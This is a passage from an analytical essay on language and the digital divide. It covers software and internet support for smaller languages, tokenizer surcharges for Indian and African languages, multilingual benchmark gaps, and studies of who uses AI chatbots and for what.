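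These results are weaker than they look. Only 0.4 percent of Setswana speakers lived in a household that paid for access in 2010, and 1.1 percent in 2012. In the main estimate, which controls for income and education, the 1.2-point advantage comes entirely from a fall among other groups. Part of that fall is probably a data error, because the recorded share of Tshivenda speakers in paying households goes from zero in 2008 to 54 percent in 2010 and back to zero in 2012. Computer ownership rose by 3.5 points among Setswana speakers between 2010 and 2012, but by 4.9 points among speakers of Sesotho and of Sepedi, two closely related languages, so something other than the Setswana menus was probably raising ownership.

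Translated menus also add very little local content, so the South African case is weak evidence of what a large amount would do. In GSMA's surveys, price and skills came ahead of content as reasons for staying offline. Missing content probably kept some people offline, but fewer than the price of a phone did.

### Going online in another language

Many of the people who did go online used a language other than their own. In *Language Choice Online*, Warschauer, El Said and Zohry (2002) surveyed a group of young professionals in Egypt, analyzed their messages and interviewed some of them. The professionals overwhelmingly used English on the web and in formal email, but in chats and informal email they often wrote Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, with numerals for sounds that English lacks, such as 3 for the consonant *ayn* and 7 for a heavy *h*.

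Part of the reason was that some computers and phones had no Arabic keyboard. Long text messages could also cost twice as much in Arabic script, because a single message holds 160 Latin characters but only 70 Arabic ones. Dialect was another reason, since Egyptians speak Egyptian Arabic but learn to write standard Arabic, which would sound too formal in a chat.

The study covered young professionals, the Egyptians most likely to know English, so it cannot show what everyone else did. It does show that the first people online managed without support for Arabic, and so had less reason to demand it. The habit of using English continued after Arabic keyboards became available. Abdelreheem (2024) examined 30 instant-messaging conversations among 60 Egyptians, along with 49 survey responses, and found that professionals and students still used English with each other.

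Bilingual users may help or hurt their own language online. In the economic model in *Language, Internet and Platform Competition*, by Klimenko, Jeon and Jullien, they do both. They gather on a foreign platform, which gives local writers a larger audience there but also makes them compete with foreign writers.

### How many languages will make it?

Kornai answered that fewer than 5 percent would. He assembled data on 8,426 languages, including some extinct and invented ones, and chose clear examples of four classes. Thriving and vital languages were in active use online, heritage languages survived online mainly through scholars, and still languages had no detectable presence. He trained a statistical classifier on these examples and used it to sort the rest by features such as the number of speakers, the quality of the Wikipedia edition and whether children were still learning the language.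 Kornai concluded that over 8,000 languages were digitally dead and at most about 420 were alive. He expected about 250 to survive online in the long run, and lowered this estimate to perhaps 200 in *A new method of language vitality assessment* (Kornai, 2015).

Many of the languages he wrote off are healthy offline. Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, has 3.8 million speakers, along with radio and television broadcasts. But Wikipedia closed its Kanuri edition for lack of native content, and a web crawl designed to find small languages found three documents in Kanuri.

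The classifier agreed with Kornai's own labels 85 to 100 percent of the time, but he had deliberately picked easy cases, so this is little evidence of how well it handles borderline ones. His bolder claim is that the languages without a digital presence have lost the ability to gain one. He had only a single snapshot from 2012 and 2013, which cannot show whether a language will never gain a digital presence or will gain one 20 years late.

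Gibson (2016), in *Assessing Digital Vitality*, raised a related objection that it was too early to give up on 95 percent of languages. Gibson works for SIL International, which publishes Ethnologue. Web crawlers do not collect text messages, and in many communities messaging is the main or only digital use of the local language. People also spell freely in messages, which makes it harder for software to identify the language. A crawler would miss romanized Egyptian Arabic, for example. Gibson therefore divided Kornai's still languages into those already used for messaging, those where the conditions for messaging exist, and those with neither. He hypothesized that messaging is a necessary step toward lasting digital use, but said this needed more evidence.

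Kornai acknowledged leaving out phones for lack of data, so Gibson is probably right that Kornai undercounted the languages people use online. But other speakers of a language can't read private messages, and companies can't use them to build spellcheckers or translation tools. Kornai's pessimism about whether languages will get good software has held up better.

### What to expect from a new technology

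The first lesson of this history is that language support comes late. Unicode added Burmese eight years after its first version. Microsoft included a Burmese font with Windows only in 2012, and Myanmar settled on one encoding in 2019. By then, most people had adopted a workaround that was hard to undo.

Support also comes first to languages with buyers, which are not necessarily the languages with the most speakers. The 16 languages with translated Apple menus in Kornai's data included Danish and Finnish, with fewer than 6 million speakers each, but not Arabic, Hindi, Bengali or any African language. Wealth alone was not enough to secure support. *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025) recounts a 2012 survey of European language technology, which found that Icelandic, Maltese and Estonian had hardly any support and that at least 21 European languages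 were in danger of "digital extinction." Public money has brought support to some languages that would otherwise have lacked it. Haitian Creole was an early addition to Google Translate, and Kornai doubts it would have had machine translation at all without DARPA, the American military's research agency. He credits European language policy for Basque's tools.

Many people whose language lacks software support switch to a larger language, and some do not switch back when support arrives. Norway has two official written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and publishes government pages in both. Users of Bokmål outnumber users of Nynorsk by about seven to one, but Kornai found 62 times as many words of Bokmål on Norwegian websites. Nynorsk had this small share despite official backing and wealthy, well-connected users. Language models learn from text on the web, so each speaker who switches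 leaves them less text in the smaller language.

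## Language in AI systems

In the 1990s a software company could add Danish to a word processor by translating the menus without changing the rest of the program. A language model instead learns to answer in Danish from Danish text, so a shortage of that text affects everything it does for a Danish speaker, from its spelling to its medical advice.

A shortage of text in a language could lead its speakers to use AI less. More than 35 million people in eastern India speak Odia, but they write little of it online, so companies collect little Odia text to train models on. The software that prepares text for a model then splits Odia into more pieces than English, which makes answers slower and more expensive, and the answers are also worse. Odia speakers may therefore use chatbots less, or use them in Hindi or English, and so write little new Odia for the next model to learn from. There is good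 evidence for the early steps, but little that speakers turn away from chatbots in Odia or that this reduces the text available for training.

### Little text, few models

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that people in rich countries have far more web pages in their languages than people in poor ones. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) studied the imbalance in AI models. They counted what developers had published for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, each December from 2020 to 2025.

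The distribution of models across languages scored 0.91 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 (all languages have equal amounts) to 1 (one language has everything). Excluding models that list many languages raised the score to 0.97. The number of speakers explains only about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Kornai found a similar mismatch in Apple's menus, which came in Danish but not in Hindi. Hobbyists also influence which languages get tools. Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when, according to Occhini and colleagues, Somali and Igbo had no machine translation.

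Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide between languages is widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. But as they acknowledge, most new English models are of no use to someone who already has several good ones. One good model for an unserved language, however, would change a lot for its speakers. The growing gap in model counts is therefore a poor measure of the growing gap in what speakers can do.

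Occhini and colleagues also compared the spread of language AI with that of mobile phones, personal computers and broadband. The older technologies spread slowly at first, along S-curves, but language AI did not. The comparison is uneven, because they measured language AI by the number of people whose language had at least one open chatbot model, whether or not anyone used it. One release covering a hundred languages can therefore add a billion people at once. Still, covering many languages in one release is a real change from the old pattern, in which companies translated menus and built keyboards one language at a time.

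### Why the same sentence costs more

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to models usually charge developers by the token. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a list that the model's developers fix before training. To make the list, software starts with the single bytes in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample, adds the joined pair to the list as a new piece, and repeats until the list has 100,000 or 200,000 entries.

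Many language models read text as tokens, which software builds by joining bytes that often appear together in a sample of text. The sample is mostly English, so English gets most of the joins, and a common word like *water* becomes one token. Computers usually store an English letter in one byte and an Odia character in three. The Odia word for water, ପାଣି, takes 12 bytes, and it becomes 12 tokens if the software never joined any of them.

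Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed that speakers of many languages paid more for poorer results.

The most recent figures for India come from Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. They work for a company that has built a competing tokenizer, but they published their counts and code. They counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and in professional translations of each. The table gives figures for the average sentence. Santali is a language of eastern India with its own script, and Sarvam 105B is a model that the Indian company Sarvam AI built for Indian languages. The last column uses OpenAI's price for GPT-5 on November 5, 2026, which was $10 per million tokens the model writes.

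| Language | Tokens, GPT-4 | Tokens, GPT-5 | Tokens, Sarvam 105B | Cost of 1,000 sentences written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 26 | 26 | $0.26 |
| Hindi | 126 | 41 | 35 | $0.41 |
| Odia | 329 | 131 | 38 | $1.31 |
| Santali | 336 | 358 | 48 | $3.58 |

An Odia sentence therefore costs five times as much to process as the same sentence in English. A model also takes about five times as long to write it, because it produces tokens one after another. The model can process only a fifth as much Odia at once, because developers set that limit in tokens too. OpenAI doubled the length of its token list between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which cut the cost of Hindi by two-thirds but did not reduce the cost of Santali.

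Text in African languages also tends to need more tokens than the same text in English. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Amharic version needed 10.0 times as many tokens as the English one in older tokenizers and 6.8 times as many in the one GPT-5 uses. For Yoruba, the ratio fell from 5.5 to 3.1.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found only 1.85 for Yoruba with the same tokenizer. He counted tokens per word, but Yoruba probably needs more words than English for the same content, which would lower the figure. Zulu packs a lot into each word, so its figure is higher per word (2.26) than for the whole text (about 1.6). Whole texts are the better basis because people pay for the whole message, however many words it takes. The kind of text also matters. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the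 Tokenization Premium*, found 2.37 for Yoruba using programming lessons, which mix in code and English terms.

Developers pay the surcharge directly. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer service bot on GPT-4o handling 100,000 chats a month would cost about 56,600 rupees in English and 283,600 in Odia, based on assumed chat lengths. People who use a free chatbot pay nothing extra, but they may reach its limits sooner. The ratio overstates the difference for newer models that write long working notes before answering, because those notes are often in English whatever the language of the question and cost everyone the same.

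The script people wrote in could affect what they paid for digital services even before AI. Egyptians once typed Arabic in Latin letters partly because a text message could hold fewer Arabic characters than Latin ones. With GPT-4, Indian languages written in Latin letters needed a quarter to a half of the tokens they needed in their own scripts. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Latin letters save few tokens for most of these languages.

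Better tokenizers can remove most of the surcharge. According to Somide, Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5 but 2.5 times as many on Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Sarvam 105B needs 1.4 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. Its price per token is so low that the Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees a month, less than a tenth of the cost of the English bot on GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

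A developer who adapts someone else's model normally keeps its tokenizer. Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam-M, was built on a model by the French company Mistral and needs 12.9 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, the same ratio as the original. This is the main point that Câmara, who runs an AI company himself, makes about "national" models built on foreign ones.

### Weaker answers

The most common benchmark for comparing how well AI systems perform in different languages is MMMLU, a set of English multiple-choice exam questions translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored about 62 percent in Yoruba, 78 percent in Swahili, and between 80 and 85 percent in most of the others. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 scored about 81 percent in Yoruba, 88 percent in Swahili, and close to 90 percent in the others. The leading models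 that Anthropic compared in late 2025 and early 2026 averaged between 89 and 92 percent across the 14 languages.

The performance gap between English and Japanese has closed. In scores Microsoft compiled on an English test and its Japanese version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English in 2023, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower in 2024. On a harder successor to the test, GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese and 85 percent in English.

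Scores in Yoruba were still about ten points behind in 2025, though that was several model generations ago. Researchers who rechecked the test's English original estimated that 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors. A model scoring above 90 percent therefore has little room to improve, and the test may no longer show a remaining weakness in one language.

MMMLU's 14 languages are a small and favorable sample. IrokoBench, a benchmark by David Adelani and colleagues, covers 17 African languages and shows much larger gaps, especially for open-weight models. The best open-weight model tested, Google's Gemma 2, reached only 63 percent of GPT-4o's performance. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones are surely better, but the gap still matters because African developers often build on open-weight models, which they can run and adapt cheaply.

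Translated exam questions may not cover what speakers of a language need to know. Singh and colleagues, who built Global MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages, found that 28 percent of the questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture. Of those that require knowledge of geography, 86.5 percent are about North America or Europe. A model's score on American history questions in Yoruba doesn't show whether it can answer a Yoruba speaker's questions about Nigerian land law or a local crop disease. CCG Delhi's *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* also criticizes the use of tests designed for other settings. Multiple-choice questions also test reading but not writing, so a model can pick the right answer in Yoruba and still write stilted Yoruba with the tone marks wrong.

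Models do worse on questions written from scratch than on the translated exam. In November 2025 OpenAI published IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions in 12 languages about Indian culture and daily life, written by 261 experts. GPT-5 scored about 35 percent. The score is low partly because OpenAI kept only questions that its best earlier models had mostly failed. The result shows that the translated exam leaves out a lot, but it cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary question in Tamil gets a bad answer.

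### How much use does language cost?

If AI answers are worse and more expensive in some languages, fewer of their speakers will probably use AI. Misra, Zamir and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried to measure this effect in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), using the company's estimates of AI use in 147 countries. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, based on a public collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. They then assigned each country to the group of its dominant language, which GPT-5 identified from the CIA's *World Factbook*.

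In 2025, 9.9 percent of working-age people in the low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3 percent in the other countries. A year earlier the figures were 8.5 and 17.2 percent. The low-resource-language countries are also poorer, so Misra and colleagues gave more weight to the other countries that resembled them in income per person, electricity, internet access and age. After this adjustment the shortfall was 2.1 percentage points. If their languages had been better supported, about 12.1 percent of people in the low-resource-language countries would have used AI instead of 10.0 percent.

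Misra and colleagues present this as a fifth of the low-resource countries' level of use. It is also less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11.4 points. On these figures, income, infrastructure and age account for most of the gap, and language for a small part.

Even the small part is uncertain. Misra and colleagues' four statistical methods gave shortfalls of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and for two of them the 95 percent confidence interval barely includes zero. Few poor countries use a well-supported language, so the weighting relies heavily on those few, and the comparison group provides only as much information as 21 equally weighted countries would.

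The classification of those few countries is a more serious problem. Chad, Benin and Senegal count as high-resource because French is an official language, though most people there speak something else at home. Haiti also counts as high-resource, though nearly all Haitians speak Haitian Creole. Angola fits the high-resource group better than it seems to, since about 70 percent of Angolans reported speaking Portuguese at home in the 2014 census. Côte d'Ivoire is in the low-resource group, although its official language is French, like Benin's. Indonesia is also in the low-resource group, although Misra and colleagues list Indonesian as a mid-resource language.

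Poor countries with a European official language probably make up much of the comparison group, because they are the natural match for poor countries without one. The study may therefore be comparing Malawi with places like Chad, where most people have the same language problem. This would make the effect of language look smaller than it is. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects, which is consistent with this explanation.

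The 2.1-point estimate is also biased in the other direction, because it is not adjusted for schooling or literacy, and countries whose languages have little text online tend to have less of both. Some of the 2.1 points may therefore be an effect of education. Microsoft's estimates for poor countries are also extrapolated from data on people who use personal computers.

The study cannot show whether the shortfall is growing. The estimate for 2024 was 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero, and a direct test estimated the change between the two years at 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0.

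### Japan and South Korea

Microsoft thinks better language support increased AI use in Japan and South Korea. In South Korea, the share of working-age people using AI rose from about 26 percent in the first half of 2025 to 30.7 percent in the second half, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. It reached 37.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 40.6 percent in the second, according to 凤凰网. Japan's share rose from about 17 percent in the first half of 2025 to 22.5 percent in early 2026 and 24.7 percent in the second quarter.

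The timing of South Korea's growth in AI use does not fit well with the idea that GPT-5's better Korean caused it. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that use there grew by 80 percent between late 2024 and the second half of 2025, which implies a starting point of about 17 percent. If the figures are comparable, use rose by about nine points before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and by about five in the half-year that included its release. Earlier models had also been improving in Korean, so language could still explain part of the first rise. But Koreans also enthusiastically used the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 to turn photographs into cartoons, which takes very little Korean. Technology Magazine also credits government policy and popular consumer features, and Digital Today mentions the ability to handle images and speech as well as text.

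Japan's AI use is hard to explain by language alone. Japanese is one of the best-supported languages in the world, and Misra and colleagues class it as high-resource, yet Japan ranked only 56th in AI use in early 2025, so something else was holding people back. When use did rise, Japanese programmers uploaded 129 percent more code changes than a year earlier, compared with a 78 percent increase worldwide. Microsoft sees this as another result of AI's improved Japanese. It could equally mean that Japanese companies were adopting AI for reasons unrelated to language, since programming depends less on Japanese than most office work does.

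AI use also rose quickly in places where language cannot be the reason. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it rose by 3.8 points in Ireland, where people had good English models all along, and by 3.4 points in Japan. (Microsoft calls Japan's increase more than three times the global average, but the global increase was 1.5 points, so Japan's was a little over twice that.) In Mongolia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which Misra and colleagues classify as low-resource, use grew by 25 to 32 percent from the first half of 2025, though, like Laos and Cambodia, they started from low levels. Models may also have improved in these countries' languages.

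Improvements in how AI systems handle Korean and Japanese probably helped increase use. A stronger test would compare groups within one country, as Quast's study of Setswana menus did, such as Koreans who read English well and Koreans who do not. If language was the obstacle, use should have risen most among those who read little or no English.

### Is more text the only remedy?

Misra and colleagues go further than recent evidence supports when they conclude that the only solution is to build large, high-quality collections of text in low-resource languages, and that technically "there is no workaround."

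Models transfer much of what they learn in one language to others. GPT-5 did slightly better on the harder exam in Japanese than in English, although far less of the web is in Japanese. Scores in Yoruba rose by about 19 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the amount of Yoruba on the web probably didn't grow enough in that time to explain the gain. OpenAI may have bought or commissioned some Yoruba text, but better models generally get more out of the same data.

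Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, is an extreme case, with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a Kalamang grammar, a word list and about 400 example sentences in its prompt. With no other training on the language, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But writing the grammar took a linguist years of work with the speakers.

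Occhini and colleagues estimate that over a thousand languages that AI does not yet serve well have the foundations for language technology, such as Bible translations, grammars and linguists' archives. Nearly 600 of these languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or other tools. The estimate is about what could be built, and they caution that it does not show whether the speakers want the technology.

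Developers can also make synthetic data by having a model write or translate text. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, included machine translations of English Wikipedia in its training collection for Indian languages. This approach works best for languages that already have a decent translation system, and that system's mistakes carry over into the training data.

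Machine translation has already damaged some editions of Wikipedia. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that almost all the articles in the Greenlandic edition were written by people who did not speak Greenlandic, many of whom relied on machine translation. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Companies train models on Wikipedia, so bad translations there can make later models translate badly. For a small language, this may be a worse problem than having little text.

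Speech is another source of training data for languages that are mostly spoken. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no speech recognition system had covered before. It got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 percent of all the languages it covers. Such a system could transcribe radio broadcasts into training text, though its errors would be included.

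Misra and colleagues are right in a weaker sense. A language needs some reliable material from people who know it, if only to check whether a model is any good, but it needs much less than English has.

### Building the data

Speakers and governments have started to collect language data themselves. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. The recordings were enough to adapt an existing English system to transcribe Māori with 86 percent accuracy. Te Hiku has refused to give them to large technology companies because it believes Māori should decide what others build with their language and share in the benefit. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also recommends development led by speakers and fair ownership of data.

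In Rwanda, volunteers working with Mozilla's Common Voice project recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda, one of the largest collections of open speech data in any language at the time. Local developers used it in a voice service that gave Rwandans information about COVID-19. The African Next Voices project, with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours of everyday speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. These amounts are large for African languages but small by the standards of English.

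Small models are a way to use such data without a large computing budget. The World Economic Forum's *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI* (2026) cites InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI built for five African languages, as an example of language work led from the Global South. InkubaLM has 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), hundreds of times fewer than leading models. Lelapa reported that it beat many larger models at judging whether Swahili text was positive or negative, and matched several on other tasks. The larger models were weak in African languages, so they were easy to match. InkubaLM's performance is good enough for sorting customer complaints, but not for a general assistant. The World Bank, in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, recommends this kind of small, task-specific AI to developing countries, ahead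 of trying to build frontier models.

India has gone furthest toward a full-sized alternative. Its government runs Bhashini, a translation service for the country's official languages, and subsidized the computing for Sarvam's large models. The clearest result so far is in tokenization. Of the outside tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues tested, only the one in Sarvam's 30B and 105B models kept every Indian language in their set below 2.6 times the token count of English. India's approach is hard to copy because the country has hundreds of millions of people online and a large software industry. A language like Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but they are spread over countries with much smaller budgets.

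Tokenizers may be easier to share. Câmara tested one that Brazilian researchers had built for Portuguese. It used fewer tokens than all six international tokenizers for 11 of the 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South that he tested, and about 24 percent fewer for Guarani and Quechua. Some of this advantage may come from spelling conventions that these languages took from Spanish and Portuguese. The tokenizer failed on other scripts, replacing up to half of some texts with a placeholder for unknown characters.

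### Translation and speech as a bridge

Older software could not compensate for its own lack of support for a language. A phone without Odia menus, for example, could not translate its menus into Odia. A language model can translate, and with speech recognition it can also work by voice, so it can sometimes compensate for missing language support.

AI that people can talk to could matter most for the roughly 740 million adults who cannot read and who got little from the text web even when it was in their language. In 2023 Indian developers released Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about government benefits. Villagers could ask by voice in any of ten Indian languages. One program transcribed the question, another translated it into English, and a language model looked up the answer, which was then translated back and read aloud.

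Each step can lose some of the meaning. If four steps each preserve it 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain preserves it about 81 percent of the time. The steps also tend to work worst in the languages whose speakers most need them. Some newer models process sound directly, which removes steps but requires speech to train on. People who cannot read the transcript have no easy way to notice transcription errors.

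Translating a question into English first still often works better than asking a weak model in the original language. In the IrokoBench tests, translating the African-language questions helped the larger open-weight models, which had been trained mostly in English. Translation can also be cheaper, since a small model can translate a long Odia document into English before an expensive model processes it.

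When AI handles other languages by way of English, it looks more like older software, which used English internally and other languages only in surface features such as menus. This may work well for someone who asks how to treat a sick goat, but it doesn't for someone who wants help with a poem or a sermon in Hausa, because the model would be working on an English version of the text.

Translating through English also affects the last step of the chain, in which little use leads to little new text. People rarely write to chatbots in languages with weak benchmark scores, so companies have few such conversations to learn from. Voice could change that, because each spoken question in Hausa adds to the data in that language. But the recordings would belong to the company that runs the chatbot, so local developers could not build on them, just as they cannot build on private messages.

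## What people do with access and what they gain

People with the same technology still differ in what they do with it and what they gain. On the internet, these differences mostly favored people who were already better off. The evidence on AI is more mixed. Chatbot users in poor countries use them more for schoolwork and less for fun than users in rich countries do, and trials have found effects ranging from large gains to losses.

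### What people did online

In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, Hargittai asked 54 adults to find five things online, with no time limit: local events, music to play, tax forms, children's art, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. Half found all five, taking between two and a half minutes and half an hour. Almost everyone found the tax forms, but only 61 percent found the comparison of candidates.

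Younger people and people with more years online did better on the test, and men and women did about equally well. Schooling made no clear difference. People with graduate degrees found more than people with bachelor's degrees, but so did people with no degree, even after Hargittai left out current students, which left only eight people without a degree. If skill comes from experience, latecomers should catch up, but the newest users were also about 12 years older on average than the most experienced ones, so age may explain part of the difference.

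Studies of what people choose to do online found a clearer link with class. In *Who Does What on the Web*, Goel, Hofman and Sirer (2012) analyzed the browsing records of 250,000 Americans whom the ratings company Nielsen tracked from June 2009 to May 2010. Social media accounted for a quarter of all page views, but a smaller share among richer and better-educated people. Adults with a postgraduate degree spent more than three times as much time on health sites as those with only some high school. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for income, age, sex and race, education was still the strongest demographic predictor of visits to news, health and reference sites, but the differences by race largely disappeared.

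*Digital Distinction* reports a similar pattern in a 2004 survey of Germans. People of high status were much more likely to use the internet for "capital-enhancing" activities, meaning those that could improve their income, knowledge or position. Better equipment and more experience explained only part of the difference.

### What people ask a free chatbot

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) uses a random sample of up to 250 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from each of 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. It includes only people with at least five conversations, leaving 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations.

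They sorted the conversations into categories that labor economists use to study how people spend their time: schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. A language model did the sorting, after reading a summary of everything the same person had asked. To check it, two researchers labeled 756 conversations by hand. They agreed with each other 70 percent of the time, and the model agreed with one of them 74 percent of the time. The model was about as reliable as a second person, but the categories are blurry, since a question about the French Revolution could be homework or curiosity.

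Schooling was the main use for most users in two-thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer countries. Daepp and Slaughter measured this relationship with a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

| Use | Rank correlation with national income per person |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.64 |
| Paid work | −0.38 |
| Personal care | 0.52 |
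| Leisure | 0.69 |
| Household tasks | 0.76 |

On the web, disadvantaged people had spent more of their time on entertainment and less on learning, but among these chatbot users, learning was most common and entertainment least common in the disadvantaged countries.

The two findings could both be true, because Goel and colleagues compared people within one country and Daepp and Slaughter compared countries. Poorer people in Nigeria might use chatbots mostly for fun while Nigerians as a whole use them mostly for school. Daepp and Slaughter could not check this because they had no information about individual users' income or education.

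They offer three explanations. First, the people who adopt AI early may differ between countries. If students are usually first, most users will be students in a country where AI has only begun to spread. Second, people may divide their tasks among several chatbots. Workers in rich countries may have moved their paid work to a subscription service and use the free one for other things. Third, people in poorer countries may really need different things from AI.

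The first explanation has some support in the data. Among people who ever used the chatbot for schooling, 58 percent used it mostly for schooling. The equivalent figure for leisure was only 31 percent. This suggests a distinct group of students rather than a little studying by everyone. The explanation also fits the web traffic figures, in which the few ChatGPT users in low-income countries visited it more often than users elsewhere. If it is right, schooling's share of AI use in poor countries should fall as more non-students start using AI.

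There is also some evidence that needs differ. Daepp and Slaughter cite a 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of what 81,000 people wanted from AI. People in poorer regions more often hoped it would help them learn or start a business, while people in richer ones more often wanted help managing their lives. A chatbot may also be better value than web search where data is expensive. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues studied 40,350 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a chatbot over 17 months, and looked up the same questions on Google. The average web page used about 3,000 times as much data as the chatbot's answer. Other teachers, who did not know the source of each answer, rated the chatbot's answers as more relevant, more helpful and more often correct. Only 2 percent of the search results contained anything from Sierra Leone.

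The schooling figure does not measure how much anyone learned. The category covers any question that looks like an assignment, so a pupil who pastes in an essay title and copies the answer counts the same as one who asks for an explanation. The six months included the long summer holiday in Europe and North America, which probably lowered the schooling share there, though many poorer countries north of the equator also had school holidays then.

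### English by default

Daepp and Slaughter also identified the language each person mostly used. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population who knew it, while in Africa, Asia and Oceania it was larger.

They then compared each language's frequency of use with how well AI systems handle it. To measure how well, they averaged the scores of 15 language models on MMLU-ProX, a difficult exam translated into many languages. The 12 languages of Europe and the Americas averaged 64.6, the 12 of Asia and Oceania 58.1, and the five African ones 41.3. For languages that scored below about 65, conversations were generally less than a hundredth as common as conversations in English. This was true even of Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Above 65, use tended to rise with the score.

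Poor performance is a plausible reason for using English, but two other things would produce the same pattern. First, in many African and Asian countries, the people with a computer and a connection are also those who went to school in English. English would be over-represented among them even if chatbots worked perfectly in Yoruba, so comparing them with the whole population exaggerates the effect of bad models. Young Egyptian professionals were already using English online around 2000, long before a chatbot's poor Arabic could have been the reason. Second, the languages that score above 65 are mostly those of richer countries, where more people use AI, and counting conversations relative to English doesn't adjust for that.

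The figure of 65 is best read as a description of 2024. Models have since become much better in many languages, which allows a stronger test of whether bad answers pushed people into English. If they did, the share of conversations in a language should have risen soon after a model improved in it, and by more than in languages where the model did not improve. Daepp and Slaughter suggest a study of this kind.

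### Who uses AI for what in Italy

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025 and collected data on their schooling and income. Of these adults, 1,533 had used a chatbot in the previous year.

The groups that lagged on the older technologies mostly lagged in using chatbots too. At the same age, income and region, graduates had 72 percent higher odds of using a chatbot than other people. Women had 60 percent lower odds than men. After Savoldi and colleagues also adjusted for experience with older language software, such as translation programs and voice assistants, the gap between men and women was five percentage points among people under 35 and 17 points among those 65 and over. Each additional kind of this software a person had used raised the odds of using a chatbot by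 86 percent.

Work or study also made up a larger share of graduates' chatbot activities, at 60 percent compared with 44 percent for non-graduates. This pattern within one rich country resembles the earlier one on the web. People with some training in AI used chatbots more often for learning, for writing and editing, and for ideas, but used them for fun or to look things up about as often as people without training.

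The survey by Savoldi and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that teaching people about AI can change what they do with it. They counted watching online tutorials as training, and people who already want to use a chatbot for work are more likely to look for a tutorial. Having an office job could also lead people both to get training and to use chatbots for work. A trial that offered training to some people and not to others would show whether training changes how people use AI.

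The sample was also unusual, because people found the survey through newspapers, mailing lists and social media, and 69 percent of them were graduates, compared with about 15 percent of Italians. Savoldi and colleagues argue that their findings are therefore conservative, since divides that appear among educated people are probably larger in the whole population. That is likely for adoption but less clear for how people use chatbots, because the non-graduates who chose to answer questions about AI may have been keener on it than other non-graduates.

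Their information about the 373 non-users is more unusual, since studies based on chatbot records leave such people out. About 40 percent did not know about chatbots or did not know how to use them, and most of that group said that help would make them more likely to start. The rest did not want to use a chatbot or saw no use for one.

### Laptops in Peru and vouchers in Romania

How people use a technology is only an indirect sign of what they gain from it, since a pupil who studies with a chatbot might have learned as much from a book. The best way to measure gains is to give the technology to some people, chosen at random, and later compare them with people who did not get it.

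From 2008, Peru's government bought 902,000 laptops through One Laptop per Child, a project that began at MIT and designed a cheap, sturdy computer for children in poor regions. Each laptop cost about $200, nearly half Peru's annual spending per primary pupil. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) studied 319 small rural schools with electricity. A lottery had assigned 209 of them to receive laptops and 110 to wait.

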